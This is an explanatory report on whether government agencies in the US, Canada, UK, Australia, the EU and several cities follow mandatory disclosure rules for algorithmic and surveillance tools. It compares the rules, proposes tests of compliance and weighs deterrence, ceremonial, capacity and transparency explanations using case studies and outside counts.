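# Do public agencies follow mandatory disclosure rules for algorithmic tools?

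## What the disclosure rules require and what counts as following them

A disclosure mandate for algorithmic tools requires a public agency to publish specified facts about a tool it uses or plans to use. These tools include police cameras, location trackers, software that scores benefit claims, and chatbots that answer questions on government websites. Governments in North America, Europe and Australia have adopted such rules since the late 2010s, mostly on the reasoning that legislators cannot oversee a tool, and citizens cannot contest it, unless they know it exists.

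The rules fall into roughly three groups. Surveillance technology ordinances are local laws that require city departments to disclose surveillance tools and, in many cities, to get council approval before using them. A second group requires agencies to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured questionnaire or report on a system's likely effects, before deploying the system. The third group requires lists or summaries. An AI inventory, which several European countries call an algorithm register, is an agency's published list of its AI uses. A transparency statement is a short public account of how an agency uses and governs AI in general.

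### Surveillance technology ordinances

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 applies only to the New York City Police Department (NYPD). Its text, in the New York City Administrative Code's *Annual surveillance reporting and evaluation*, covers equipment, software and systems that can collect, retain, process or share audio, video, location, thermal, biometric or similar information. It excludes routine office equipment, parking ticket devices, technology used mainly for internal communication, and cameras that protect city infrastructure.

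For everything else, the NYPD must publish what New York calls an impact and use policy. The policy must have ten parts, including the tool's capabilities, the rules for using it, whether the department seeks a court's authorization first, how long it keeps the data, who outside the department can see it, and any potentially disparate impact on groups that the city's human rights law protects. The NYPD must post a draft at least 90 days before it uses a new tool. The public then has 45 days to comment, and the department has up to 45 more to post the final version. Tools already in use in 2020 had a separate 180-day deadline. A new use or an enhancement of a tool requires an addendum to its policy.

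The police do not need outside approval at any step in this sequence. The police commissioner must consider the comments, but the council does not vote. A lawyer from the Policing Project, a group at New York University School of Law, urged the council to require that it approve each policy and to add enforcement mechanisms.

The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 56* (2025) tightened the required contents of the NYPD's policies. The original wording left room for one policy to cover several products, but each "distinct" technology now needs its own. Technologies are distinct if they differ in function, so a fixed camera and a camera with facial recognition count separately. Policies must now also name the manufacturer, the product and the outside bodies with access to the data. The NYPD may withhold a product name if publishing it would endanger people or interfere with an active investigation,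 but it must publicly explain why, and the city's commissioner of investigation may report that it withheld a name improperly. The NYPD had 270 days, until early February 2026, to update its old policies. A companion act, the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 54* (2025), covers what the NYPD must give the Department of Investigation, including data access and retention terms from recent contracts.

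San Francisco's Chapter 19B, passed in 2019, covers city departments generally and makes the disclosure document part of a political decision. According to the San Francisco Fire Department's *Surveillance Technology Reports* page, it applies to technology that handles information that is, or could be, associated with an individual or group. A department first sends an impact report to the city's Committee on Information Technology, which drafts a use policy, considers it at a public hearing and makes a recommendation. The Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, then decides by ordinance. A department needs that ordinance before it seeks money for a tool, acquires or borrows one (even for free), uses one for a new purpose, or arranges to receive data regularly from someone else's tool.

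The rule has considerable exceptions. Departments could keep using tools they already had in 2019 until the San Francisco Board of Supervisors acted on a policy for each. In an emergency, a department can use an unapproved tool for up to seven days and must report to the Board within 60 days. In March 2024, voters passed Proposition E, which loosened the rule further for the police. The police may now use a new tool for a year before submitting a policy, and may keep using it after that unless the Board rejects the policy. Also in 2024, the Board required committee staff to publish, every six months from March 2025, the number of tools in use that still lack an approved policy. Official counts of missing documents are rare, and this one is useful, although it can include only the tools the committee knows about.

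### Canada's impact assessments

Canada's federal government requires disclosure based on the type of decision a system is used for, whatever technology the system uses. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to systems that make, or help an official make, an administrative decision, meaning one that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The responsible official must complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the final results before the system goes into production. The government amended the directive in June 2025 but kept the duty to publish. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger accountability for senior officials among the changes.

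According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, about 97 institutions must comply with the directive for systems they developed or bought after 1 April 2020 and for older ones they have significantly modified. The directive applies even when a human makes the final decision, since showing an officer a score or a summary counts as partial automation. It also covers systems that do not use AI, but not programs that only apply a fixed legal criterion, such as a minimum age, because these do not replace anyone's judgment. Pilots that affect real clients are covered, but experiments on sample data are not. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of its founding statute.

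The assessment is a scored online questionnaire. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, it has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may deduct 15% from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%.

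Suppose a system scores 90 risk points, which is 53% of 169 and makes it Level III, "high impact". If the department also earns 62 mitigation points, just over the threshold, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II. Under the 2023 text of the directive, a Level III system needed approval from the department's deputy head, and a human had to make the final decision. Neither requirement applied at Level II.

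Departments score their own systems, and the Secretariat instructs them to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. On risk questions, a lower score makes a system look safer, so a department can publish a complete assessment on time and still understate the risk.

### Inventories, records and statements

The US federal government requires agencies to inventory their AI uses each year. Executive Order 13960 created this requirement in December 2020, and Congress later wrote it into statute, according to FedScoop, a news outlet on federal technology. The current rules are in memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Like the statute, the memorandum covers independent regulatory agencies, which the executive order had left out. The memorandum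 creates no rights for the public.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to send OMB their inventories by 22 December 2025 and post the public version by 28 January 2026. Agencies must list uses at every stage from development to retirement, whether they built the AI or bought it, and when in doubt they should "err on the side of inclusion". Twenty common commercial uses, such as drafting documents, transcribing meetings and generating code, need only a collective entry. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies file no inventory, and the rules also exempt national security systems and most research. An agency may withhold an entry that the law protects from release, but not to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. An agency with no AI must post a notice to that effect.

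Each agency decides which of its AI tools are high-impact, and that label determines how much a tool's entry must contain. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy* reports the same definition. Entries for deployed high-impact tools have nine extra fields, covering matters such as testing, independent review and appeals. Agencies must also publish their reasons for waiving any required safeguard, and they must pause or stop high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum requirements, as the law firm Hunton notes in *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

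The United Kingdom requires one record per tool under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government made mandatory for central departments in February 2024 and settled in detail that December. The rollout began with 17 bodies, including the Home Office and the tax authority. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a record for a tool that has reached the pilot or production stage and either significantly influences a decision-making process with public effect or interacts directly with the public. Whether a tool is in scope depends more on how it is used than on its technology. Software that turns handwriting into text is out of scope in an archive but in scope when it reads application forms, because errors on some people's handwriting could affect their applications.

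The UK exemptions follow freedom of information law. Officials are to publish what they would release if someone requested the full record, which usually means blurring or removing a few fields. If they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, they publish nothing, so an outsider cannot tell whether the tool is exempt or the agency neglected to publish its record.

Australia requires the least detail. Under the Australian Government's *Standard for AI transparency statements*, each covered agency must publish a statement that classifies its AI use by broad pattern and domain, notes where the public may interact with AI or be significantly affected by it, and describes safeguards and monitoring. Agencies must review the statement at least once a year. They do not have to list individual uses, so even a carefully written statement does not show what share of an agency's tools it covers.

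The table sets the six rules side by side. Penalties are mostly absent.

| Rule | Who publishes what | When | Main exemptions | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, POST Act | Police: a use policy for each distinct technology | Draft 90 days before use | Office equipment, parking ticket devices, internal communication, infrastructure cameras | Department of Investigation | None in the text |
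| San Francisco, Chapter 19B | City departments: an impact report and a use policy, for the Board's approval | Before seeking funds or acquiring; police have a year from first use | Emergencies; police cameras and drones under separate rules; some tools of the district attorney and sheriff | Committee on Information Technology; Board of Supervisors | Court orders and legal fees, if the city leaves a breach uncorrected for 30 days |
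| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | About 97 institutions: an algorithmic impact assessment for each system | Before production | Unmodified systems from before April 2020, tests, national security systems, the revenue agency | Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat | Any measure under the Financial Administration Act that the Treasury Board finds appropriate |
| United States, M-25-21 | Federal agencies: an AI inventory | Yearly | Defense Department, intelligence agencies, national security systems, most research | OMB, the Government Accountability Office, inspectors general | None in the reporting guidance |
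| United Kingdom, ATRS | Central government bodies: a record for each tool | From the pilot stage, with no fixed date | Tools without public effect; information exempt under freedom of information law | No auditor in the policy; a government team advises | None in the policy |
| Australia, transparency statements | Non-corporate federal entities: one statement each | From 28 February 2025, with yearly review | Defence portfolio and intelligence agencies | Digital Transformation Agency receives updates | None in the standard |

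### The European Union's postponed duties

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, will also require public bodies that use high-risk systems to register the use in an EU database and assess its effects on fundamental rights. Both duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amending regulation, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which moved the main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. These include systems for biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) adds law enforcement.

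The amended Article 113 of the EU AI Act delays Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. The fundamental-rights assessment (Article 27) is in Section 3, so it is postponed to December 2027. The registration duty (Article 49) is in Section 5, which is not among the delayed sections. But it concerns high-risk systems, and the provisions that make a system high-risk are in Section 1, so the most likely reading is that public bodies will have nothing to register before December 2027 either. Until then, evidence about Dutch and French agencies has to come from their national rules and registers.

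### Four tests of compliance

An agency can follow one part of a disclosure mandate and break another, so it helps to split compliance into four tests.

- **Filing:** did the agency publish the required document, and on time?
- **Coverage:** what share of the tools within the rule's scope appear in the published documents?
- **Content:** does the document give the required facts in a form a reader can use?
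- **Conduct:** does the agency use the tool as its published document says?

The US Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small firms with loans and advice, posted its first AI inventory in March 2026, two months after that year's deadline, as Bracken reported for FedScoop in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The delay was a modest filing failure. The agency's inspector general then found a coverage failure, because the inventory omitted a pilot program for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general also believed that the pilot counted as high-impact AI, but SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. If the SBA deployed the tool under the managers' reading, its inventory entry would look complete without the nine extra fields for high-impact AI, and the public would never see that information. Someone who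 checked only whether the SBA had an inventory would have marked it compliant from March onwards.

Conduct is the hardest of the four to observe, because it means checking whether the agency does what its published document says. If a use policy promises that officers delete footage after 30 days, only system logs, an audit or a leak can show whether they do. None of the rules makes the evidence needed for such a check routinely public. Local Law 56 comes closest, because it requires the NYPD to keep an internal record of many of the times it gives surveillance data to outside bodies, but the NYPD does not have to publish that record.

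A deployment effect, which is separate from all four tests, is a change that the disclosure mandate causes in what an agency buys, uses, limits or drops. An agency could pass every test and run the same tools it would have run without the mandate. If an agency dropped a tool to avoid writing the use policy, that would be a real effect, but it would leave no document. Showing an effect requires some comparison with what the agency would have done without the rule, which counting filings can't provide.

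### The denominator problem

Most claims about compliance are about the share of covered agencies or tools that follow a rule. Calculating that share requires the true number of agencies or tools the rule covers, which is usually missing.

A hypothetical agency has 40 tools, 30 of which fall within the scope of the rule. The agency has filed documents for 20 of the 30, and 10 of those documents have usable content.

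| Rate | Calculation | Can an outsider calculate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Filed documents with usable content | 10 of 20, or 50% | Yes |
| Coverage | 20 of 30, or 67% | No: needs the 30 |
| In-scope tools with a usable document | 10 of 30, or 33% | No: needs the 30 |
| Tools within scope | 30 of 40, or 75% | No: needs both totals |

An outsider can read the 20 documents and check their dates against any fixed deadline, which is enough to work out the content rate and apply part of the filing test. The outsider can't see the figure that matters most to a resident, the one-in-three chance that a tool within the rule's scope has a document worth reading. None of these figures measures conduct.

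Even the agency may miscount the tools it must disclose, because someone has to decide which ones the rule covers. If it has filed documents for 20 tools, and its lawyers read the definition narrowly and count only 22, it will sincerely report 91% coverage. Under a narrow enough reading, the agency would file a nil return, an official report that it has no tools within the rule's scope. Trends are also hard to interpret, because an agency that files 25 documents next year may have become more open or may have bought five more tools.

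The number of disclosures can also differ from the number of tools. Before 2025, the NYPD could describe several products in one policy, and the US collective entries similarly group everyday software.

The number of agencies that a disclosure rule covers is often uncertain. The Government of Canada gives its total as "approximately 97", and the UK policy left officials to settle which arm's-length bodies were in scope. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the scheme, failed to reach a small number of entities before the first deadline of 28 February 2025. Two of them, the Australian Accounting Standards Board and the Office of the Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, learned of the requirement on 26 March and complied the next day. An outside count in early March would have recorded them as non-compliant or left them out.

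Outsiders can still narrow the range. Suppose a journalist goes through the invented agency's purchase records and finds 12 tools that are plainly in scope, 8 of which have filed documents. Adding the other 4 to the 20 tools with filed documents gives at least 24 tools in scope, so coverage is at most 20 of 24, or 83%. This ceiling holds if the journalist has read the scope correctly. The journalist could also treat the 12 tools as a sample and estimate coverage at 8 of 12, or 67%. That implies a total of 30 tools, which is exactly right in this example.

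The method assumes that a tool with a purchase record is as likely to have a filed document as any other in-scope tool, which is true in the example but may not be in practice. Free trials, software that staff wrote themselves and equipment borrowed from another agency may have no contract, and they also seem the most likely to be missing from the published documents. If so, the sample would overstate coverage, perhaps by a lot.

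## Why agencies would or would not disclose: theory and officials' accounts

When an agency fails to publish a required document, it may have decided not to, or it may never have realized that the rule applied. The two failures look identical from outside but need different remedies. Researchers have four main explanations for why agencies do or don't disclose, and each predicts a different pattern of filings.

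### Deterrence

Economists usually treat compliance as a comparison of costs. An agency files a document when

C < pS + B

where C is the cost of disclosing, p is the chance that someone detects a missing document, S is what the resulting sanction would cost the agency, and B is anything the agency gains from publishing even if nobody enforces the rule, such as public trust.

The figures below are invented to show how the terms interact. Suppose a use policy takes 200 hours of staff time at $75 an hour, so C is $15,000.

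| Case | C | p | S | B | pS + B | Does the agency file? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool, rare checks | $15,000 | 10% | $100,000 | $2,000 | $12,000 | No |
| Ordinary tool, more checks | $15,000 | 15% | $100,000 | $2,000 | $17,000 | Yes |
| No sanction, certain detection | $15,000 | 100% | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 | No |
| No sanction, large benefit | $15,000 | Any | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
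| Controversial tool, more checks | $65,000 | 15% | $100,000 | $2,000 | $17,000 | No |

With a $100,000 sanction, the agency files for an ordinary tool once the chance of detection passes 13%, which is (15,000 − 2,000) / 100,000. With no sanction, the chance of detection doesn't matter, and the agency files only if B is greater than C. This case matters because most disclosure rules for algorithmic tools have no stated penalty. In practice S is rarely exactly zero, since bad press or an awkward legislative hearing also hurts an agency.

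An agency that discloses a tool has to write the description, and it also risks starting a political fight or helping people evade the tool. Officials at the Dutch consumer and markets regulator told NL Digital Government, a Dutch government website, that they describe some algorithms only in broad terms because full detail could undermine their oversight work. The last row of the table adds $50,000 for such risks, which raises the required chance of detection to 63%. If deterrence is the right explanation, missing documents should be concentrated among the tools an agency least wants to discuss.

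An agency can also choose how much to write. If the checker confirms only that a document exists, a two-page version that costs $1,500 avoids the same sanction as the $15,000 version. Filing the short version may be worthwhile even when S is zero, as long as it brings most of the $2,000 benefit. The cost calculation alone therefore gives some reason to expect thin documents.

A weakness of the inequality is that B can be adjusted to fit almost any result. If an agency files without being threatened, an economist can always conclude that B must have been large. The theory is testable only if someone estimates the costs and benefits before seeing whether the agency files.

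### Ceremonial compliance

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations often adopt formal procedures because society regards the procedures as proper, whether or not they improve the work. They called these shared expectations "myths", meaning that people take them for granted. Organizations that conform gain legitimacy and resources.

Following the procedures strictly would often get in the way of the work, so organizations let their staff's daily practice differ from their formal structure. Because close inspection would expose the difference, managers and overseers tend to avoid inspecting closely and rely on what Meyer and Rowan called "a logic of confidence and good faith".

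For disclosure mandates, the theory predicts that agencies will generally file the required documents, fill them with formulaic content, and use the tools much as they would have anyway. Unlike simple deterrence, it predicts filing even when nobody would punish an omission, because a respectable agency is supposed to have an AI inventory.

### Limited capacity

An agency may want to comply but lack the staff, expertise or records to do it. Suppose the hypothetical agency with 30 tools in scope needs 200 hours to prepare each tool's document, or 6,000 hours in total. One employee working 1,800 hours a year would need more than three years to finish. A fine would not speed this up unless the agency responded by hiring someone or moving staff from other work.

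This explanation predicts that even willing agencies will file late and incompletely, that their answers to technical questions will be the weakest, and that small agencies will generally do worse than large ones. It also predicts that agencies will be no more likely to leave out embarrassing tools than other tools.

These causes can operate together. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research that traced gaps in AI documentation to scarce resources, weak incentives, a lack of good faith and a poor fit with how organizations work.

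### Targeted transparency

Targeted transparency policies require organizations to publish standardized information for a specific purpose, as nutrition labeling rules do to improve diets. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) analyzed eighteen such policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for. They also warned that policymakers must keep ahead of disclosers who look for loopholes.

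In *Targeting Transparency*, the same three researchers later described the steps a disclosure policy needs to succeed (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013). People must see the information, understand it and use it in their choices. The discloser must then notice the changed behavior and respond in a way that serves the policy's goal. The researchers call these steps the "action cycle", which breaks if any step fails.

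The theory is mostly about whether disclosure works, but it also has an implication for compliance. If nobody uses the documents, the agency gains little by writing them well, and few people will notice when they go out of date. Public agencies are a hard case because residents can't switch police departments the way shoppers switch cereals, so any response to what an agency discloses has to come through journalists, legislators, courts or voters.

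Weil and colleagues also cite research that found some chemical companies cut toxic pollution after learning that they would have to report it, without waiting for the public or press to respond. They cite studies that found similar behavior among drinking water agencies. Preparing a disclosure document could therefore affect an agency even if nobody reads it.

### Two privacy assessments of the same technology

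The closest thing to a controlled test comes from an older US disclosure rule. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to complete a privacy impact assessment (PIA) before they develop or buy information technology that handles identifiable personal data, and to publish it if practicable. In its guidance, OMB told agencies to identify the risks, discuss alternatives and explain their resulting decisions.

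Bamberger and Mulligan (2008), in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, compared how two departments assessed the same technology, radio-frequency chips that a scanner can read without contact. The State Department planned to put them in passports, where they would hold the bearer's personal details and photograph. Its seven-paragraph assessment did not mention the chip technology or identify any privacy risk.

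State's officials knew of at least one, "skimming", which means reading a chip without its owner's knowledge. Documents the department later released under freedom of information law show that they had discussed it as early as January 2003. The department did not order tests for skimming until February 2005, several months after it completed the assessment. After public criticism, State added a locking code, encryption and shielding in the passport cover, and the rollout slipped by a year.

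The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) planned to put similar chips in foreign visitors' arrival and departure forms under its US-VISIT program. Its two assessments, of 8 and 33 pages, described the system's architecture and data flows and listed each threat with a countermeasure. OMB's guidance let agencies decide whether to assess systems that held only foreigners' data, so DHS did more than the rule required.

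Deterrence can't easily explain the difference, because both departments faced the same weak threat of enforcement. Nobody had yet challenged a PIA in court, and OMB had left privacy to a policy analyst with limited authority over agencies.

Bamberger and Mulligan point instead to how DHS had organized its privacy work. By statute, DHS had a chief privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, who reported directly to the secretary and had his support. Kelly hired privacy specialists from several disciplines and placed some inside operating units, including US-VISIT. State's senior privacy official was the assistant secretary for administration, who had many other duties. In terms of the inequality, Kelly's office reduced the effort of writing a good assessment and made it more valuable to people inside DHS.

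They also credit an outside committee of privacy and security experts that Kelly helped create. This part of the explanation is weaker, because DHS announced the committee's first members in February 2005 and both assessments in the comparison date from 2004. The committee may have influenced later work on US-VISIT, but it can hardly have improved those two assessments.

State's assessment fits ceremonial compliance well. A lack of privacy staff may have contributed, but it would not fully explain why the document omitted a risk that officials had been discussing for over a year. The comparison covers only two projects, though. DHS as a whole lacked a compliant assessment for 76% of its covered systems in 2006, after Kelly had resigned, according to agencies' own figures. State reported assessments for 151% of its covered systems because of inconsistent terminology, and it had not publicly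 posted half of the assessments listed on its website.

Across the government, agencies reported a complete and current assessment for 84% of the systems they acknowledged were covered. Such a high rate under a rule with almost no enforcement suggests that agencies often file without much threat of penalties. However, the figure is self-reported, and some agencies may have feared for their funding because the guidance told them to submit assessments with their budget requests.

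The 2006 figures date from only four years after the act, and enforcement can develop later. Congress modeled the PIA loosely on the environmental impact statement, which the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires for major federal projects. Many agencies resisted that law at first. Then a White House council issued increasingly detailed guidelines, and courts began to stop projects with costly injunctions. Agency employees credit this oversight with making their agencies take environmental concerns seriously.

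The history supports the deterrence explanation, because S rose from almost nothing to the cost of a halted project. It isn't a clean test, since the council's guidelines also made the statements easier to write. Privacy assessments don't seem to have followed the same path. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has since made 62 recommendations to agencies about their privacy programs. EPIC, a privacy campaign group that has tried to force agencies to produce the assessments, describes a "consistent failure" to comply.

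Recent AI inventories also point to differences between agencies. Das and colleagues followed the same federal AI uses from 2024 to 2025 and compared the answers to four questions that were required in both years. One agency supplied 89% of the new answers, and another accounted for 84% of the answers that disappeared. Size may explain some of this, because an agency with many entries has more answers to gain or lose. But the pattern is hard to explain if each tool's own features determine how well an agency documents it.

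### Seattle's unrecognized algorithms

All four explanations tend to assume that officials know which tools a rule covers, which is not always true. In *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2019) studied Seattle's 2017 surveillance ordinance and surveyed similar efforts in five other cities. They found notable cases in which government employees did not recognize that surveillance tools already regulated by the city relied on algorithms or machine learning.

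This was not necessarily a breach of the ordinance, which covers surveillance technology whether or not it contains an algorithm. But if the same employees had been asked for an AI inventory, they could have left those tools out in good faith. Raising the penalty would do little to get a tool disclosed if nobody thinks of it as AI, although it might prompt an agency to check more carefully. Young and colleagues recommend finer legal distinctions between types of system, and risk assessment tools that would identify the algorithmic parts.

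Seattle faced obstacles besides recognition. Two years after the ordinance passed, Government Technology's *Seattle Inches Forward on Surveillance Tech Oversight* described its implementation as bogged down.

The city has since made the screening more systematic. According to the City of Seattle's *Q2 2025 Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2025), staff assess proposed technologies against the legal definition of surveillance technology, and the city publicized the process by emailing all employees and meeting with managers. If the city discovers that a department acquired a technology outside the process, its chief technology officer informs the council. The screening and publicity should reduce honest mistakes, and informing the council adds a small sanction for going around the review, though only if someone discovers the purchase.

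When an agency misapplies a definition, it is difficult to tell whether it was confused or wanted to avoid reporting. In the US inventories, Das and colleagues traced 272 uses that agencies had labeled as affecting rights or safety in 2024. By 2025, agencies had placed 44 of them outside the high-impact category that replaced those labels, so the agencies no longer had to report on impact assessments, monitoring and appeals for those uses. Most of the 44 entries gave either no reason or a template sentence. Some of the changes may have been legitimate corrections, but an agency that wanted to cut its paperwork would have made the same changes.

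### The British rollout

The British government made the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory for central departments in 2024. The Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom* quotes Elena Hess-Rheingans, who was responsible for helping departments adopt the standard. She said the mandate had won the support of ministers and senior officials, but that agreement in a meeting did not mean teams would submit records immediately.

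Her team at the Government Digital Service therefore worked in phases, starting with the main departments and then moving to high-priority arm's-length bodies, which operate with some independence from ministers. The team worked with chief data officers to map their departments' algorithmic tools, complete the required records and identify new tools to add. The Open Government Partnership account attributes the slow start to the volume of information departments had to search, and to the need for support, cultural change and time. The public register held 59 records at that point, in 2025.

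A later account, *Designing transparency for government AI*, puts the total at 125. It reports that the government kept its promise to publish records by the end of 2025 for all in-scope tools that departments had identified by March that year. The promise did not cover departments' associated public bodies. It also relied on departments to identify their own tools, so a tool that a department had missed by March would not count as a missing record.

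The register more than doubled without any formal penalty, which is good evidence that patient administrative help can produce filings. It is weaker evidence that a lack of capacity caused the delay, because the officials applied pressure while they helped. Once a central team has a list of a department's tools, it can easily see which records are missing, so p is close to 100%. A public deadline also makes a missing record embarrassing for ministers. The effects of help and pressure cannot be separated using the officials' account.

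### Dutch officials and their registers

Most research on AI inventories starts from the published entries, and fewer studies interview the people who write them. de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, interviewed four employees of a Dutch city that was among the country's first to adopt an algorithm register. Three worked on algorithm governance, and the fourth managed Avola, software that applies legal rules to help caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits.

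The city's public register states that the city completed a fundamental rights assessment of Avola, but does not include the findings. City staff gave the researchers the full assessment. Its answer to a question about error metrics described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". It also stated that the city did not track error metrics, so no measurements supported that description.

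Based on an interview with a governance staff member, de Troya and colleagues think a lack of expertise or resources was the likely cause. They add that the contractor that built Avola may have tested it rigorously without the results being included in the assessment. Either way, an early adopter that cooperated with outside researchers still produced a weak answer, which fits limited capacity better than concealment. The public entry looks more ceremonial, because readers learn that an assessment exists but nothing about its quality.

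Other Dutch research found less innocent behavior. Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet (2023), in slides on how organizations fill their registers, list "gaming the system" at the review stage, just before publication, and uneven attention to keeping entries current. Nieuwenhuizen (2025) concludes in *Algorithm Registers* that registers are "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" for the organizations that complete them, but not yet a meaningful tool for transparency.

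*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that registering a system made civil servants think about whether it was justified, its legal basis and how they managed its risks. This resembles the early responses that Weil and colleagues describe, and it goes against the strictest version of ceremonial compliance, in which paperwork does not change the work. The finding does not show that anyone changed or dropped a system afterward.

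The same study gives some support to the theory of targeted transparency. Oversight authorities and civil society groups, the readers most able to act on a register, told Nieuwenhuizen that the information was of limited use. An employee of a municipal ombudsman's office told de Troya and colleagues that the register gives "the illusion of explanatory power". The theory's action cycle stops early if even specialists can't use the entries.

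These Dutch findings apply only partly to binding rules. Peljto and colleagues describe even the most developed register standards as voluntary, and they report Nieuwenhuizen's finding that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. The interviews were with register staff in one early-adopting city, so they provide little evidence about why those municipalities registered nothing.

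### Why officials would blame resources

Interviews with officials will tend to overstate how often a lack of staff explains missing documents, even if many of the officials who mention it are right. It is about the safest reason they can give, because they can admit the failure without saying that anyone chose to withhold the document, and it helps with the next budget request. An official who held back a document to avoid a public argument has little reason to tell an interviewer.

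A lack of resources can also reflect an agency's priorities. Suppose an agency pays $2 million for a tool and then cannot find $15,000 to document it, which would have added less than 1% to the cost. The employee assigned to write the document may have no time, while the managers chose to spend the money elsewhere. An interview with only the employee would capture the lack of time but miss the managers' choice.

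These accounts also depend on who was interviewed. The British account comes largely from the team running the program, which depends on departments' goodwill and so has reason to be tactful about them. For their comparison, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed two former officials who had held privacy leadership roles, including Kelly, to whose decisions they attribute much of DHS's success. Their documentary evidence is stronger, since anyone can compare the published assessments.

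Other evidence could help distinguish a lack of resources from a lack of will. If staffing is the main obstacle, documents should be missing for many mundane tools, and the backlog should shrink after the agency hires people to clear it. If documents are missing mostly for controversial tools, reluctance becomes more likely, though such tools may also need longer legal review. Checking this requires a list of tools compiled by someone other than the agency. Internal records can test an official's explanation more directly. The passport documents, for example, showed that State had discussed skimming long before it published an assessment that listed no risks.

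## Outside researchers' counts of published inventories, records and statements

Outsiders can rarely list the tools an agency uses, but they can count the documents it has published online. Researchers in the United States and Australia have done this by listing the bodies that a disclosure mandate covers, searching for each body's document, and recording whether the documents they find contain particular facts.

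The search measures whether agencies filed documents and the coding measures what those documents contain, but neither can show much about coverage or conduct. Listing the covered bodies has caused the most trouble, because governments often haven't published such a list and researchers have had to build their own from directories that officials compiled for other purposes.

### US federal agencies in late 2022

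Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) carried out the first systematic count in the United States in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*. They checked how far the federal government had implemented two executive orders and a statute on AI, including Executive Order 13960, which created the inventory requirement. They searched mainly in October and November 2022, so their figures describe the early years of the rule.

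The researchers divided the three laws into 45 requirements and looked for public evidence that someone had met each one. They report that they could verify 11, or "roughly 27 percent". Agencies had missed the deadline for seven more, and the researchers could not confirm the status of the other 26. These counts add up to 44, not 45, and 11 is only 24% of 45. A count of 12 would fix both errors. Either way, about a quarter of the requirements were verifiably complete. Most of the others were unverified, but this does not show that agencies failed to meet them, since some requirements did not oblige anyone to publish proof. GAO reached a similar conclusion a year later about several key requirements.

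The executive order requiring inventories did not list the agencies it covered, so the researchers compiled their own list. They started with 278 agencies in a sourcebook from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. They removed the Defense Department's agencies, the intelligence agencies and 19 independent regulators, all of which the order exempted, leaving 220. To find each agency's inventory, they checked the web address that the order's rules prescribed, ran a general web search, searched the agency's site, and looked through the library on AI.gov, the government's AI website.

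The inventories had been due in March 2022, so by then they were at least seven months late. The share of agencies without one depended heavily on which agencies the researchers counted.

| Agencies counted | Without an inventory | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All, with sub-agencies counted separately | 168 of 220 | 76% |
| All, grouped under parent agencies | 61 of 78 | 78% |
| More than 400 employees, counted separately | 78 of 125 | 62% |
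| More than 400 employees, grouped | 21 of 37 | 57% |
| Known to use AI, counted separately | 23 of 49 | 47% |
| Known to use AI, grouped | 11 of 23 | 48% |

The grouped rows treat a department and everything beneath it as one agency, so the Federal Aviation Administration counts as part of the Transportation Department. The guidance did not specify whether a sub-agency should file its own inventory, and almost all the published ones came from parent agencies. (For the last row, the text of the paper gives 11 as the number of agencies that did publish, which would put the share without an inventory at 52%.)

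The last two rows are the most informative because they cover agencies where an earlier ACUS study had documented machine learning, whereas other agencies might have published nothing because they had no AI to report. Nearly half of the agencies in these rows had no inventory. The ACUS evidence dated from 2019, so a few of the projects may have ended by 2022. The study also used a narrower definition of AI than the executive order did, so the group probably leaves out many agencies that had something to report.

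The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) published a return that listed no AI, although the ACUS study had found some there. Lawrence and colleagues counted HUD as compliant in the first four rows, where they checked only whether a document existed, and as non-compliant in the last two.

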